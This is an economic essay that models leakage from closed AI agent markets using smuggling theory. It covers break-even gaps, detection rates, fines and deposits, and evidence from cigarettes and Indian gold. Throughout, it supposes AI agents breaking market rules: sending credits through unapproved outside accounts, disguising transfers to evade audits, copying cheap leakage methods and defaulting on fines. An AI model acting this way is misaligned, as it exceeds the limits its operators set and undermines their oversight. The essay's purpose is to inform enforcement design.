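# What smuggling models predict about leakage from closed AI agent markets as the value inside grows

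## Closed agent markets and the basic smuggling calculation

In a closed AI agent market, AI agents trade with one another and may deal with the human economy only through approved exchanges. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model, that buys, negotiates or runs code for a person or firm. The market's boundary is the set of rules and technical limits that separate it from the human economy, and its gateways are the approved, monitored points where value may cross. Leakage is value crossing the boundary in breach of the market's rules. A leakage channel is any unapproved arrangement that carries value across, such as two agents settling a deal through an outside account.

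Economists have studied a similar problem, smuggling, since the eighteenth century. When a good sells for more on one side of a border than on the other, someone can profit by carrying it across, and a ban will deter that person only if the likely penalty and the other costs of crossing cancel out the profit. No published study appears to have applied this reasoning to agent markets. The calculation for agent markets is therefore a derivation that uses invented numbers, though most of its terms have counterparts in published models of smuggling.

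### Sandbox economies and their boundaries

The standard vocabulary for these markets comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. In one of its examples, two assistants acting for different users try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. Agents can make thousands of such decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time, and any guardrails have to be in place beforehand.

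Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by their origin and by the permeability of their boundary. People may build one intentionally, for example to experiment safely, or one may arise spontaneously as people adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is the extent to which events on one side of the boundary can affect the other, and an impermeable boundary seals the sandbox off from the human economy. Origin and permeability vary independently, so an intentional market can be permeable and a spontaneous one can be fairly closed, perhaps because people and agents find it awkward to transact with each other.

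Research simulations are the clearest cases of intentional, sealed markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source platform for running controlled experiments on agent markets before anyone deploys them. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in charge of a simulated economy set on the real map of Pokhara Lakeside, Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. Money in that economy only changes hands, and the researchers checked each agent's wealth against its transaction record. Nobody has much reason to smuggle in a market like this, since simulated wages can't be spent outside the simulation.

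At the other extreme, AI agents in a spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox take part in the existing human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead close to this outcome, and they see a danger that a failure among agents could spread through the permeable boundary into the wider economy. Such a failure could resemble the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

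The market needs some opening to the outside, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". The agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which use ordinary money. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes one compromise, a separate currency for agents that an organisation can exchange for ordinary money to secure a budget for computing time or for acting in the real world, with regulation and some human oversight of the exchange. A follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes a more insulated arrangement, with vetted gateways for incoming data and human checks on what agents send out.

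A closed agent market is an intentional sandbox with a boundary that is mostly, but never wholly, impermeable. The operator writes the rules, but the rules alone do not determine how permeable the market is. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, one that results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls. They say the degree of insulation depends on, among other things, the fraction of all economic activity that passes through the sandbox. How well the boundary holds therefore depends partly on what participants find worth doing, and the smuggling calculation is a way to estimate that.

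### A market in compute credits

Suppose an operator runs a closed market for agents working on a public research project. The agents trade compute credits, each good for a fixed amount of processing time. The operator subsidises the credits, so they cost $10 each inside the market, while buyers outside would pay more for the same processing time. The rules forbid selling credits outside the market. A trader who buys them inside and sells them outside leaks the subsidy into the human economy.

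Designers of agent markets have already encountered a similar problem. *SYLVA* (2026) describes a clearinghouse through which agents pay for services, and lists hidden reselling that the clearinghouse's receipts don't record among the problems still to solve. It proposes that service providers tie their wholesale discounts on API access (access for software rather than people) to tokens with a verified history. Like the subsidy in the compute-credit example, a wholesale discount makes something cheaper for insiders than for everyone else.

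Two quantities describe the incentive to smuggle. The unit value, v, is the price of one unit on the cheaper side of the boundary, which is also what the trader loses if the operator confiscates it. The price gap, g, is how much more the unit sells for on the other side. If outside buyers pay $13 for a credit that costs $10 inside, then v is $10, g is $3, and the gap ratio, g/v, is 0.3.

Gaps across real borders can be far wider. Ferrier's *Illicit Agricultural Trade* (2008) opens with a newspaper report on chickens smuggled from China, where they cost 30 cents a pound or less, into Vietnam, where they could sell for a dollar or more. That is a gap of at least 70 cents and a gap ratio above 2. The boundary can also lie within a country. In *Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure*, Jensen, Thursby and Thursby (1988) applied their model to cigarettes moving between American states, where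 differences in state tax created the gap. They cite an estimate that cigarette tax evasion cost governments in the high-tax states $391 million a year in the mid-1970s.

The same reasoning covers goods moving inward. Suppose the rules keep unvetted data out of the market, and agents inside would pay $13 for a dataset that costs $10 outside. The outside is now the cheaper side, but v is still $10 and g is still $3, so the calculation is the same.

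### Expected profit on a batch

If nobody enforced the rules and crossing the boundary cost nothing, a trader who moved a batch of q credits across it would gain the price gap g on each credit, or qg in all.

Enforcement changes this through the detection probability, d, which is the chance that the operator catches the batch. Suppose the operator confiscates the whole batch when it does. With probability 1 − d the trader gains g on each unit, and with probability d the trader loses v on each unit. The average result per unit is

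(1 − d)g − dv.

A trader who is detected loses v, not v + g, because the trader gave up a credit that would have sold for v inside the market and never received the higher price.

Moving a unit also takes some effort, such as splitting up transfers or disguising records. Call this handling cost c per unit. The trader pays it whether or not the operator catches the batch, so it comes off in full:

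(1 − d)g − dv − c.

Jensen and colleagues include the same kind of cost, such as special packaging, a payment to a foreign supplier for a false invoice, or a bribe to a customs official.

Two further costs do not depend on the size of the batch. The fixed penalty, S, is a sum the trader forfeits on detection, such as a deposit left with the operator. Its average cost is dS. American quarantine law has similar penalties. Ferrier reports base penalties of $5,000 per animal or shipment under the animal health statute and a flat $10,000 under the plant health statute, though the authorities can raise both. The channel cost, F, is what the trader pays to open a leakage channel, for example by setting up an outside account and finding a go-between. The trader pays F in full even if the batch never arrives.

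Multiplying the per-unit result by q and subtracting the two fixed items gives the expected profit on the batch:

**q[(1 − d)g − dv − c] − dS − F.**

The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by everything the trader loses if detected, or d(qv + S). *Smuggling and Parallel Markets for Exports* (Fausti, 1991) uses a slightly narrower definition, the probability of detection multiplied by a monetary penalty, whereas the version for compute credits also counts the confiscated goods. Some enforcers add a fine of f times the value of the units they catch, which would change dv to dv(1 + f). The running example has no such fine.

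Jensen and colleagues have already published the per-unit part of this formula. They write the expected profit on a smuggled unit as the probability of success times the selling price, minus the purchase price and the cost of smuggling. In the notation for compute credits, that is (1 − d)(v + g) − v − c, which simplifies to (1 − d)g − dv − c. Their model has no fines, so S is an addition to it, as is the one-off cost F. Ferrier's model includes a per-unit fine and assumes that a trader gets nothing for goods the authorities intercept.

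For example, suppose a trader moves 1,000 credits worth $10 each across a price gap of $3 per credit. Handling costs $0.50 per credit, the channel costs $900, the detection probability is 5%, and the fixed penalty is $2,000. If the batch gets through, the trader gains $3,000 and pays $1,400 in costs, for a profit of $1,600. If the operator catches it, the trader loses the $10,000 of credits, the $2,000 penalty and the same $1,400 in costs, or $13,400 in all. The expected profit is therefore 95% of $1,600 minus 5% of $13,400, or $850. At a price gap of $2, the same batch has an expected loss of $100.

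### The break-even gap

Somewhere between $2 and $3 lies the price gap at which the trader expects neither profit nor loss. This is the break-even gap, the smallest gap at which a given batch can cross without an expected loss. To find it, set the expected profit to zero and move the fixed items to the other side:

q[(1 − d)g − dv − c] = dS + F.

Divide by q, add dv + c to both sides, and divide by 1 − d:

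**break-even g = [dv + c + (dS + F)/q] / (1 − d).**

With the numbers above, dv is $0.50, c is $0.50, and the fixed items come to ($100 + $900)/1,000, or $1.00 per credit, for a total of $2.00. Dividing by 0.95 gives about $2.11, a gap ratio of roughly 21%. The division is necessary because the trader collects the gap only on the 95% of batches that get through, and the income from those must also cover the failed batches.

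The oldest algebra of this kind is in a 1764 essay by the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, translated into Portuguese as *Tentativa analítica sobre o contrabando*. Beccaria asked how much of a cargo a merchant must get past customs to end up with his starting capital if he loses the rest. His answer was u²/(u + t), where u is the value of the goods and t is the tax on them, so half the cargo must get through when the tax equals the value. If we write v for u and g for t, the share that must get through is v/(v + g). Setting that share equal to 1 − d gives a break-even gap of dv/(1 − d), which is the formula for compute credits with handling cost, fixed penalty and channel cost all at zero. It would put the break-even gap at about $0.53, a quarter of the full figure.

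The nineteenth-century economist John Ramsay McCulloch wrote in *McCulloch on Smuggling* that traders value the risk of detection at some average rate, and that smuggling starts as soon as duties exceed that rate. His tobacco example shows how much the costs that Beccaria left out can matter. Tobacco cost 8 to 10 pence a pound in the nearby continental ports, and the British duty was at least 42 pence. With a price of 9 pence and a duty of 42 pence, a smuggler breaks even under Beccaria's rule if about one cargo in six lands safely. McCulloch, who allowed for the expenses of smuggling, thought the trade paid well if one cargo in three landed safely.

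A threshold such as the break-even gap marks the point at which smuggling a particular batch becomes profitable, but it doesn't predict how much value will cross in total. McCulloch reported that secretly bringing French silk into Britain cost roughly 15% of its value, while the duty was 30%, so smuggling was very profitable. Yet informed estimates, which were rough guesses about a hidden trade, suggested that only a third to a half of imported silk escaped the duty.

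The table splits the break-even gap for compute credits into its four parts, then shows what happens when the operator doubles either the detection probability or the fixed penalty. Entries are rounded, so the parts in a column can add up to a cent more or less than the total.

| Part of the break-even gap | Base case | d doubled to 10% | S doubled to $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscated credits, dv/(1 − d) | $0.53 | $1.11 | $0.53 |
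| Handling, c/(1 − d) | $0.53 | $0.56 | $0.53 |
| Fixed penalty, dS/q(1 − d) | $0.11 | $0.22 | $0.21 |
| Channel cost, F/q(1 − d) | $0.95 | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| **Total** | **$2.11** | **$2.89** | **$2.21** |

In the base case, the channel cost is the largest part of the total, at about 45%. The $2,000 fixed penalty adds only 11 cents per credit, because the trader faces it one time in twenty and spreads it over 1,000 units.

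Doubling detection raises the break-even gap by 78 cents, while doubling the fixed penalty raises it by about 11 cents. Detection has the larger effect because a trader who is caught loses the batch as well as the deposit, and the batch is worth $10,000, five times the fixed penalty. A higher d therefore raises the expected loss of both and leaves fewer successful batches to cover the costs, whereas a higher S raises only the expected loss of the deposit. To match the effect of doubling detection, the operator would have to raise the fixed penalty from $2,000 to about $16,900. The formula doesn't determine which policy is cheaper, since it has no term for what detection costs the operator.

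### What the calculation assumes

The trader in this calculation is risk-neutral, so only the average outcome matters. A 5% chance of losing $13,400 counts the same as a certain loss of $670. Fausti notes that Martin and Panagariya's influential 1984 smuggling model also assumes risk neutrality. In his own model, firms differ in their attitude to risk, and a risk-averse firm starts smuggling only when the expected gain over legal trade includes a premium for bearing the risk. For a risk-neutral firm, that premium is zero. Ferrier points out that some minimum gap remains even then, because the trader still has to cover the expected cost of getting caught.

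The calculation also assumes that the trader bears the penalty and knows d. Whoever decides to move the batch loses the credits and the deposit if the operator catches it, so an AI agent and the person or firm behind it are treated as a single party. Jensen and colleagues make the same assumption about d when they give firms rational expectations, which means the detection rate a firm expects is the true one.

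The calculation also simplifies the market. It assumes that the operator catches all of a batch or none of it, that d stays the same whatever the batch size, and that one batch is too small to move prices. In practice, smuggling tends to narrow the price gap that makes it profitable. Ferrier explains in *The Economics of Agricultural and Wildlife Smuggling*, a 2009 report for the US Department of Agriculture, that traders carry more goods across until the remaining gap is too small to make another shipment worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the trader has already found a buyer, so it leaves out search speed, the rate at which an agent finds trading partners across the boundary.

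People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what happens as the value inside a closed agent market grows. One view is that a fixed boundary fails as value grows, because the price gap widens while penalties and channel costs stay where the operator set them. McCulloch similarly held that no vigilance or severity could stop the smuggling of heavily taxed goods. A second view is that enforcement can keep pace, because the operator can raise penalties as the stakes rise. The economics of law enforcement has a rule for this, which a survey on FindLaw gives for risk-neutral offenders: the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. A third view is that smuggling models misdescribe software agents. Gurney (2026) argues in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that familiar economic institutions suit participants who each persist as one person and learn skills instead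 of copying them, and that engineered agents need not be like that.

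## The view that growing value defeats a fixed boundary

Suppose the operator of the compute-credit market never changes its rules. The detection probability stays at 5%, the fixed penalty at $2,000 and the channel cost at $900 while the value inside the market grows. The penalty and the channel cost then shrink relative to the profit from a successful batch.

How quickly the boundary fails depends on what is growing. Traders may move more credits, each credit may become more valuable, or the price gap may widen relative to the price of a credit.

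### Volume, price and the gap ratio

Suppose credits still cost $10, but a trader now moves 10,000 at a time instead of 1,000. The channel cost and the average cost of the fixed penalty still total $1,000 per batch, so they fall from $1 to 10 cents per credit. Confiscation risk and handling each add 50 cents per credit, bringing the total to $1.10. Dividing by 0.95 gives a break-even price gap of about $1.16, compared with $2.11 for the batch of 1,000. At a gap of $1.50, the trader would expect to lose $575 on the small batch and make $3,250 on the large one.

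Growth in volume lowers the break-even gap only if the batches get bigger. If the market grows because ten times as many traders each move 1,000 credits through their own channels, each trader still needs a gap of $2.11. Confiscation risk and handling apply to every credit, so even a very large batch doesn't break even at a gap below about $1.05.

Growth in prices works differently. Suppose the batch stays at 1,000 credits and outside buyers always pay 15% more than the inside price. When a credit costs $10, the gap is $1.50 and the trader expects to lose $575. When a credit costs $20, the gap is $3 and the trader expects to gain $350. Each extra dollar on the price adds 15 cents to the gap. The trader collects that 95% of the time, for an average of 14.25 cents, and loses the extra dollar 5% of the time, for an average of 5 cents. The net gain of 9.25 cents per credit for each dollar of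 price covers the $1.50 per credit in handling and fixed costs once the price reaches about $16.20. At that price, the $2,000 penalty equals about 12% of the batch's value, down from 20% when a credit cost $10.

Price growth can't defeat every boundary, though. If outside buyers paid only 5% more, each extra dollar of price would add 4.75 cents to the trader's expected gain and 5 cents to the expected loss, so higher prices would make leaking less attractive. Prices that rise far enough will overcome any fixed penalty, but only when the gap ratio is above d/(1 − d), or about 5.3% when the detection probability is 5%.

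The gap ratio can also rise. If credits still cost $10 inside but outside demand for processing time keeps growing, the break-even gap stays at $2.11 and leaking becomes profitable once the outside price passes $12.11. The operator could also make leaking profitable by accident if it made its subsidy more generous. With an outside price of $11.50, cutting the inside price from $10 to $9 widens the gap from $1.50 to $2.50 and lowers the break-even gap slightly, to $2.05, because the trader has less to lose from confiscation.

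A growing market will probably see more than one of these changes at once, and they reinforce each other. If the gap ratio stays at 15%, increasing the amount a trader moves from 1,000 to 2,000 credits lowers the break-even price from about $16.20 to about $10.80.

### Gold smuggling into India

Indian gold is a recent test of two of these kinds of growth, because both the import duty and the price of gold have changed a lot. A smuggler avoids the duty and the sales tax, so the gap ratio is roughly the combined tax rate. India raised the duty from 6% to 15% in May 2026. According to Reuters' *India's gold tariff hike fuels smuggling revival, squeezes banks and refiners* (2026), the increase brought the combined rate to 18.45%, and a smuggler could make more than 2.5 million rupees, about $26,000, on a one-kilogram bar.

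Gold smuggling has followed the duty closely. Business Standard's *Customs duty hike takes the shine off organised gold trade; smuggling rises* (2026) cites estimates from the World Gold Council, an industry association, that about 50 tonnes of gold were smuggled in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 3 tonnes a year earlier. When the government cut the duty in July 2024, smuggling fell from 24 tonnes to 3 within a quarter.

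Officials and traders describe something like a threshold. Revenue intelligence officers quoted in The Hitavada's *Gold smuggling explodes Post duty hike 150 kg seized since May 13* (2026) say smuggling is largely under control when the duty is around 9% or lower, and that smugglers become more active when it reaches 15%. The World Gold Council's head in India said in Business Standard's *India's gold tariff hike boosts grey market, hurts organised trade* (2026) that an 18% difference "almost spurs an entire industry". Seizures also rose, from 86 kilograms between 1 April and 12 May to 161 kilograms between 13 May and 30 June. Because the second period was a week longer, the daily rate rose by about 60%, and some of the increase could reflect more searching.

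The evidence that rising prices defeat a fixed boundary is much weaker. Between the duty cut of 2024 and the increase of 2026, the Indian price of gold roughly doubled while the duty stayed at 6%. NDTV's *As Prices Surge Amid Festive Demand, Gold Smuggling Spikes In India* (2025) reported that the margin on a smuggled kilogram had risen from 630,000 rupees to more than 1.15 million, and customs officials said that smuggling had increased. But in the figures that Business Standard analysed, smuggling stayed between 3 and 8 tonnes a quarter. Smuggling averaged about 34 tonnes a quarter from 2013 to 2019, when the duty was 10% and gold cost less than 25% of its May 2026 price.

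The duty on 10 grams of gold rose from at most about 3,000 rupees in that earlier period to about 8,500 rupees by May 2026. If smugglers' costs were mainly fixed in rupees, this increase should have attracted more of them. Inflation explains part of the difference, since smugglers' own expenses will have risen too. But the more natural explanation is that most of their costs rise with the value of the gold, as the loss from confiscation does. Doubling the price would then have little effect on smuggling, while raising the duty rate would have a large one.

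The evidence from gold therefore supports the claim about the gap ratio far better than the claim about prices. In an agent market, whether the claim about prices holds depends on how much of a trader's cost is fixed. The fixed penalty and the channel cost make up half of the total in the compute-credit example, but that share is an assumption.

### From one trader to a whole market

How much leaks in total depends on whether traders all face the same costs.

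The simplest case comes from Bhagwati and Hansen's *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (1973), which began the modern economic theory of the subject. The paper treats smuggling as trade that uses up extra resources, so a smuggler gets fewer imports for the same exports than a legal trader would get at world prices. The legal trader pays the tariff instead. If the extra cost of smuggling is constant and the same for everyone, competition leaves only the cheaper route, and the two can coexist only if they cost exactly the same. For example, if smuggling adds 25% to the cost of a good, everyone trades legally when the tariff is 20% and smuggles when it is 30%.

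Bhagwati and Hansen also consider smuggling costs that rise with the amount smuggled. Smuggling then expands until its cost equals the tariff, and legal trade supplies the rest. But the constant-cost version worries an operator most, because it predicts that leakage jumps from none to complete at the threshold.

Jensen and colleagues built their model to explain markets in which some firms smuggle and others don't. A limited number of importers compete by choosing how much to sell. Each also chooses what fraction of its imports to smuggle, hiding those goods among its legal ones. A firm smuggles if

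p\*t > γe.

Here p\* is the world price of the good and t is the tariff rate, so smuggling one unit saves p\*t in tariffs. The level of enforcement is e, and γ measures how costly smuggling is for a particular firm, so smuggling one unit costs that firm γe. If the tariff on a $10 good is 20%, a firm that can smuggle a unit for $1.50 will do so, and a firm that would have to spend $2.50 will pay the $2 tariff.

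The chance of detection doesn't appear in this condition because, in the model, a firm that smuggles only a tiny fraction of its goods almost never gets caught. Detection limits how large that fraction becomes. The compute-credit formula doesn't treat small leaks as nearly safe, so there the chance of detection affects whether anyone leaks at all.

In this model, smugglers and legal traders can coexist only if their costs differ and competition is weak enough to keep the market price above what legal traders pay, tariff included. If any number of low-cost smugglers can enter, they push the price down until firms that only trade legally can't stay in business. In Fausti's model, the two can coexist because firms instead differ in their aversion to risk.

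Jensen and colleagues compared their model with 232 observations of cigarette sales in 29 American states from 1975 to 1982. Smugglers bought mostly in North Carolina, where the tax was low, so the researchers tested whether the difference between a state's tax and North Carolina's helped explain the state's legal sales per person. They controlled for prices at home and in neighbouring states, income, the previous year's sales and a time trend. Without smuggling, the tax difference should have had no separate effect.

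The tax difference did have an effect, but the evidence is modest. The t-ratio, which compares the size of an estimate with its uncertainty, was 1.67 in one version of the test and 1.97 in the other, significant at the 10% and 5% levels respectively. Smuggled cigarettes ought to replace legal ones, yet legal sales were slightly higher where the tax difference was larger. Jensen and colleagues argue that the effect could go in either direction, because the test leaves out enforcement and other influences connected with the tax difference. They may be right, but then the result points to commercial smuggling without measuring how much there was.

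Their other test used prices. In earlier models of hidden smuggling, every firm smuggles and the retail price falls below the full cost of a legal pack. The researchers compared prices with estimated legal costs over eight years in six states that had reported serious problems with counterfeit tax stamps. The price was below the legal cost in only 7 of 48 cases by one measure of distribution costs, and in 16 by another. This fits a market in which only some firms smuggle. It would fit a market with no smuggling equally well, so the conclusion relies on separate law enforcement evidence that smuggling was common.

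A later study, *Interstate Cigarette Bootlegging* (Thursby and Thursby, 1994), gives firmer support. It estimates the smuggled share of sales directly, using 760 observations from 1972 to 1990, and clearly rejects the hypothesis that this share was zero. It also finds that a higher federal cigarette tax increases the share, even though the tax applies in every state and leaves the gap between states unchanged. The tax raises costs for all firms, and the smuggled share rises if the firms that trade only legally cut their sales by enough. Leakage can therefore account for a larger share of a market without any change in the price gap.

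### Why leakage may rise gradually or jump

The two models differ mainly in how much costs vary between traders. Suppose ten traders could each leak a batch of 1,000 compute credits. They face the same penalty, handling cost and detection probability as before, but their channel costs range from $40 to $1,750 in equal steps. The average is $895, close to the original $900. Their break-even gaps range from $1.20 to $3.00 in steps of 20 cents.

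Another hypothetical market has ten nearly identical traders, with channel costs between $850 and $950 and break-even gaps between $2.05 and $2.16. The average trader is almost the same in both markets, but the totals change very differently as the gap widens.

| Price gap | Credits leaked, varied costs | Credits leaked, near-identical costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.50 | 2,000 | 0 |
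| $1.90 | 4,000 | 0 |
| $2.30 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| $2.70 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| $3.10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On a graph of total leakage against the price gap, the varied market's curve would rise in ten even steps. The near-identical market's curve would stay at zero until the gap passes $2.05, then climb steeply to 10,000 credits at $2.16 and stay there. The height of the curve at any gap is the share of traders whose break-even gap is lower, and its steepness depends on how many traders have break-even gaps near that gap. Bhagwati and Hansen's constant-cost case is the extreme version, in which every trader has the same break-even gap and the curve rises vertically.

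The same contrast appears if prices rise at a constant gap ratio of 15%. In the varied market, the first trader starts to leak when a credit costs about $6.90 and the last when it costs about $25.40. In the near-identical market, all ten start between about $15.70 and $16.80. The operator of the varied market gets early warning, since two of the ten traders are already leaking at $10. In the near-identical market, the price could rise from $10 by more than half with no leakage, and then all ten traders would start leaking within the next dollar or so.

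AI agents may well resemble the near-identical traders. Jensen and colleagues attribute the differences between firms to managers' experience, their ties to suppliers or officials, and what they know about enforcement. Agents that run on the same model with the same tools would start with much the same skills and information. They could also copy a method that works. If all ten traders in the varied market learned to open a channel for $40, their break-even gaps would all fall to $1.20. At a gap of $1.50, leakage would then rise from 2,000 credits to 10,000 without any growth in value. This resembles the entry of unlimited low-cost smugglers, which drives out legal traders in Jensen and colleagues' model.

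However, agents running identical software may still face different costs. The firms behind them may have different outside accounts and business contacts, give their agents different instructions, and accept different levels of risk. Nobody appears to have measured how much break-even gaps vary in an agent market, and the prediction of a sudden jump depends on that variation being small.

### Whether leakage limits itself

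One objection is that leakage narrows the price gap, as Ferrier observed of smuggled farm goods, so the first leaks should discourage later ones.

This price effect can substantially reduce leakage. Suppose each leaked batch lowers the outside price by 10 cents, and the gap would be $2.90 with no leakage. If the gap stayed at $2.90, nine of the ten varied traders would leak. With the price effect, only six do. Their six batches narrow the gap to $2.30, and a seventh would narrow it to $2.20, less than the $2.40 that the seventh trader needs. Among the near-identical traders, seven leak instead of ten.

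The price effect also makes leakage rise gradually instead of suddenly. The first of the ten near-identical traders starts leaking when the gap would be about $2.15 without leakage, but all ten leak only once it would be about $3.16. Leakage therefore jumps suddenly only if it barely affects the gap.

In the compute-credit market, that condition could easily hold. Buyers in the human economy may use so much processing time that a few thousand leaked credits have little effect on what they pay. Inside the market, the operator subsidises credits to keep the price at $10, so heavy buying by smugglers doesn't raise it. Leakage would have to be large relative to outside demand before the price gap closed.

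In the third quarter of 2026, smuggling supplied about 37% of India's gold. Business Standard reports that the domestic price averaged $43 an ounce below the full cost of legal imports, the largest discount on record, and that the World Gold Council blamed both smuggling and sales of old jewellery. The duty was worth about $639 an ounce, so even if smuggling caused the whole discount, it had removed only about 7% of the gap that the duty created. Smuggled gold itself can sell at a larger discount. In June, dealers told Reuters that grey-market sellers were offering more than $200 an ounce off, roughly a quarter of the tax they had avoided, and were still making large profits.

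A lower price can even encourage smuggling if traders can also move goods across the border legally. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a fall in the market price leads each smuggling firm to smuggle a larger fraction of its goods, because the tariff it saves on each unit hasn't changed but the goods it might lose to confiscation are worth less. The same could happen to compute credits if the operator let traders export them through a gateway for a fixed fee. Under an outright ban there is no fee to avoid, so a lower outside price reduces the profit from leaking.

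A narrowing gap can limit leakage but not end it, because if the gap became too small to reward any trader, the leaks would stop and the gap would widen again. Growth also raises the limit. If the gap without leakage rises from $2.90 to $3.50, the number of varied traders who leak rises from six to eight, and all ten near-identical traders leak.

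## The view that enforcement can keep pace with value

Rising prices made leaking profitable in the compute-credit market because the penalty stayed at $2,000 while the batch grew more valuable. An operator could set the penalty as a multiple of the value of what the trader tried to leak. The penalty would then double whenever the price doubled, so higher prices alone would never make leaking worthwhile. This works only if the operator can collect the fines and keeps catching the same share of leaks, which takes more auditing as the market grows.

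### Penalties that grow with the batch

Suppose the operator confiscates every batch it catches and adds a fine of f times the batch's value. If f is 3, a trader caught with $10,000 of credits loses the credits and pays another $30,000. Handling, the channel cost and the fixed penalty can be left out for now, because they only make leaking less attractive and matter less as prices rise. The expected profit per credit is then

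(1 − d)g − dv(1 + f).

Divide by v and write r for the gap ratio, g/v. Leaking doesn't pay if (1 − d)r is no more than d(1 + f). Collecting the terms in d gives

**d ≥ r/(1 + r + f).**

The condition doesn't depend on the price of a credit or the size of the batch. At a gap ratio of 15%, an operator that relies on confiscation alone has to catch about 13% of batches. If it also imposes a fine of three times the value, catching about 3.6% is enough. An operator that catches 5% needs a fine of at least 1.85 times the value, or $18,500 on a batch of 1,000 credits at $10 each.

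The $18,500 comes from comparing a trader who succeeds with one who gets caught. At a 5% detection rate, the difference between the two outcomes has to be at least 20 times the $1.50 price gap, or $30 per credit. A caught trader misses out on the $1.50 and loses a $10 credit, so the fine has to make up the other $18.50. This is close to the rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, except that the trader's gain replaces the harm.

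If this fine replaces the $2,000 penalty, a trader who leaks 1,000 credits expects to lose $1,400 whether a credit costs $10 or $1,000. The terms that depend on value cancel, so the loss consists of $500 for handling and $900 for the channel. Under the fixed penalty, the same trader would expect to lose $575 at a price of $10 and gain $7,750 at a price of $100.

### Fewer audits and larger fines

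An operator can reach the same level of deterrence with many audits and small fines or with few audits and large ones. The standard analysis of this choice is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and money.

Catching offenders takes police and court time, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to everyone else. If offenders are risk-neutral, the authorities can therefore save money by lowering the probability of conviction and raising the fine to compensate. In Becker's model, the cheapest policy is then to make that probability as close to zero as possible and the fine very large.

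The table applies this to a batch of credits worth $10,000, again with a gap ratio of 15%.

| Detection probability | Smallest sufficient fine, as a multiple of value | Fine on the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | $3,500 |
| 5% | 1.85 | $18,500 |
| 2% | 6.35 | $63,500 |
| 1% | 13.85 | $138,500 |
| 0.1% | 148.85 | $1,488,500 |

The fine rises faster than detection falls, because fewer audits also mean fewer confiscations.

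Becker gives reasons to avoid the bottom of this table. People who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and the evidence he cites on seven serious crimes in the United States usually fits this pattern. Very harsh punishments can also lower the chance of conviction, because judges and juries may refuse to convict. The operator of an agent market could likewise be tempted to ignore a violation if enforcing its rules meant ruining a large customer over a small batch. The operator also can't assume that AI agents respond to a stated fine as the formula predicts.

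### Fines on the price gap

A fine proportional to the credits' value keeps up with higher prices and bigger batches, but not with a gap that widens relative to that value. If the gap on a $10 credit rises from $1.50 to $3, the smallest fine that deters smuggling at a 5% detection rate rises from 1.85 to 4.7 times the credit's value.

Economists have dealt with a similar problem in tax evasion, using models that Rablen describes as little more than an application of Becker's analysis. In Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 model, the fine depends on how much income the taxpayer hid. A higher tax rate makes hiding a dollar more rewarding but leaves the fine on that dollar unchanged. Balassone and Jones (1998) explain that evasion in this model could rise, fall or stay the same when the tax rate goes up.

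Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that the result changes if the fine depends on the evaded tax instead. Suppose the fine is twice the evaded tax and the tax rate rises from 20% to 40%. The saving from hiding $100 of income doubles from $20 to $40, but the fine also doubles, from $40 to $80. A risk-neutral taxpayer has no more reason to evade than before. A risk-averse taxpayer may have less, because the higher tax leaves them poorer and economists usually assume that poorer people take smaller risks with their money. Piolatto and Rablen set out the resulting prediction that higher tax rates reduce evasion.

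The operator of the credit market could copy Yitzhaki's fine by charging a multiple of the price gap. At a 5% detection rate, a trader succeeds 19 times for every time it gets caught, so a total penalty of 19 times the gap cancels the expected gain, whatever the gap's size. For the running batch, that penalty would be $28,500. Confiscation already costs the trader $10,000, so the fine would be the same $18,500 as before. Unlike the earlier fine, this one would rise automatically if outside buyers started paying more, but the operator would need a reliable record of the outside price.

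Balassone and Jones report that critics found Yitzhaki's prediction counterintuitive, and most of the empirical evidence suggests instead that people evade more when tax rates rise. An operator needs only a weaker result, that wider gaps don't make leakage more attractive, but evidence against Yitzhaki's prediction is also a reason to doubt this one. Indian gold does little to settle the question, because a confiscated bar is worth the same to the smuggler whether the duty is 6% or 15%, so at least that part of the penalty works like a fine on the gold's value.

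### Traders who cannot pay

A large fine deters only a trader who can pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since they lose everything either way. In the paper's model of strict liability, people with few enough assets take no care to prevent accidents.

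The same problem would bring back the threshold in the credit market. Suppose credits cost $100 each, so the fine on a batch of 1,000 is $185,000, and a trader has $20,000 left after buying the batch. If the trader could pay the whole fine, it would expect to lose $1,400 by leaking. Because it can lose only $20,000 on top of the credits, it expects to gain $6,850.

AI agents could make this problem worse. A firm could give an agent just enough money for one deal, let it default on any fine, and start another the next day. One remedy Shavell considers is to make someone else liable, provided that person has assets and some control over the party who causes the harm. For an AI agent, that person would most obviously be its owner. Pommey (2026) finds that when a firm's principal and agent may be unable to pay, it matters which of them the regulator fines, and that the best policy can be to put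 the whole penalty on the principal.

The operator could also collect the money in advance. A trader would have to deposit $18,500 before holding $10,000 of credits, and the operator would keep the deposit if it caught the trader leaking them. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses a similar rule, which lets only people with a minimum level of assets take part in an activity. A deposit is more secure than that rule, because people can move assets in their own accounts out of reach before anyone collects.

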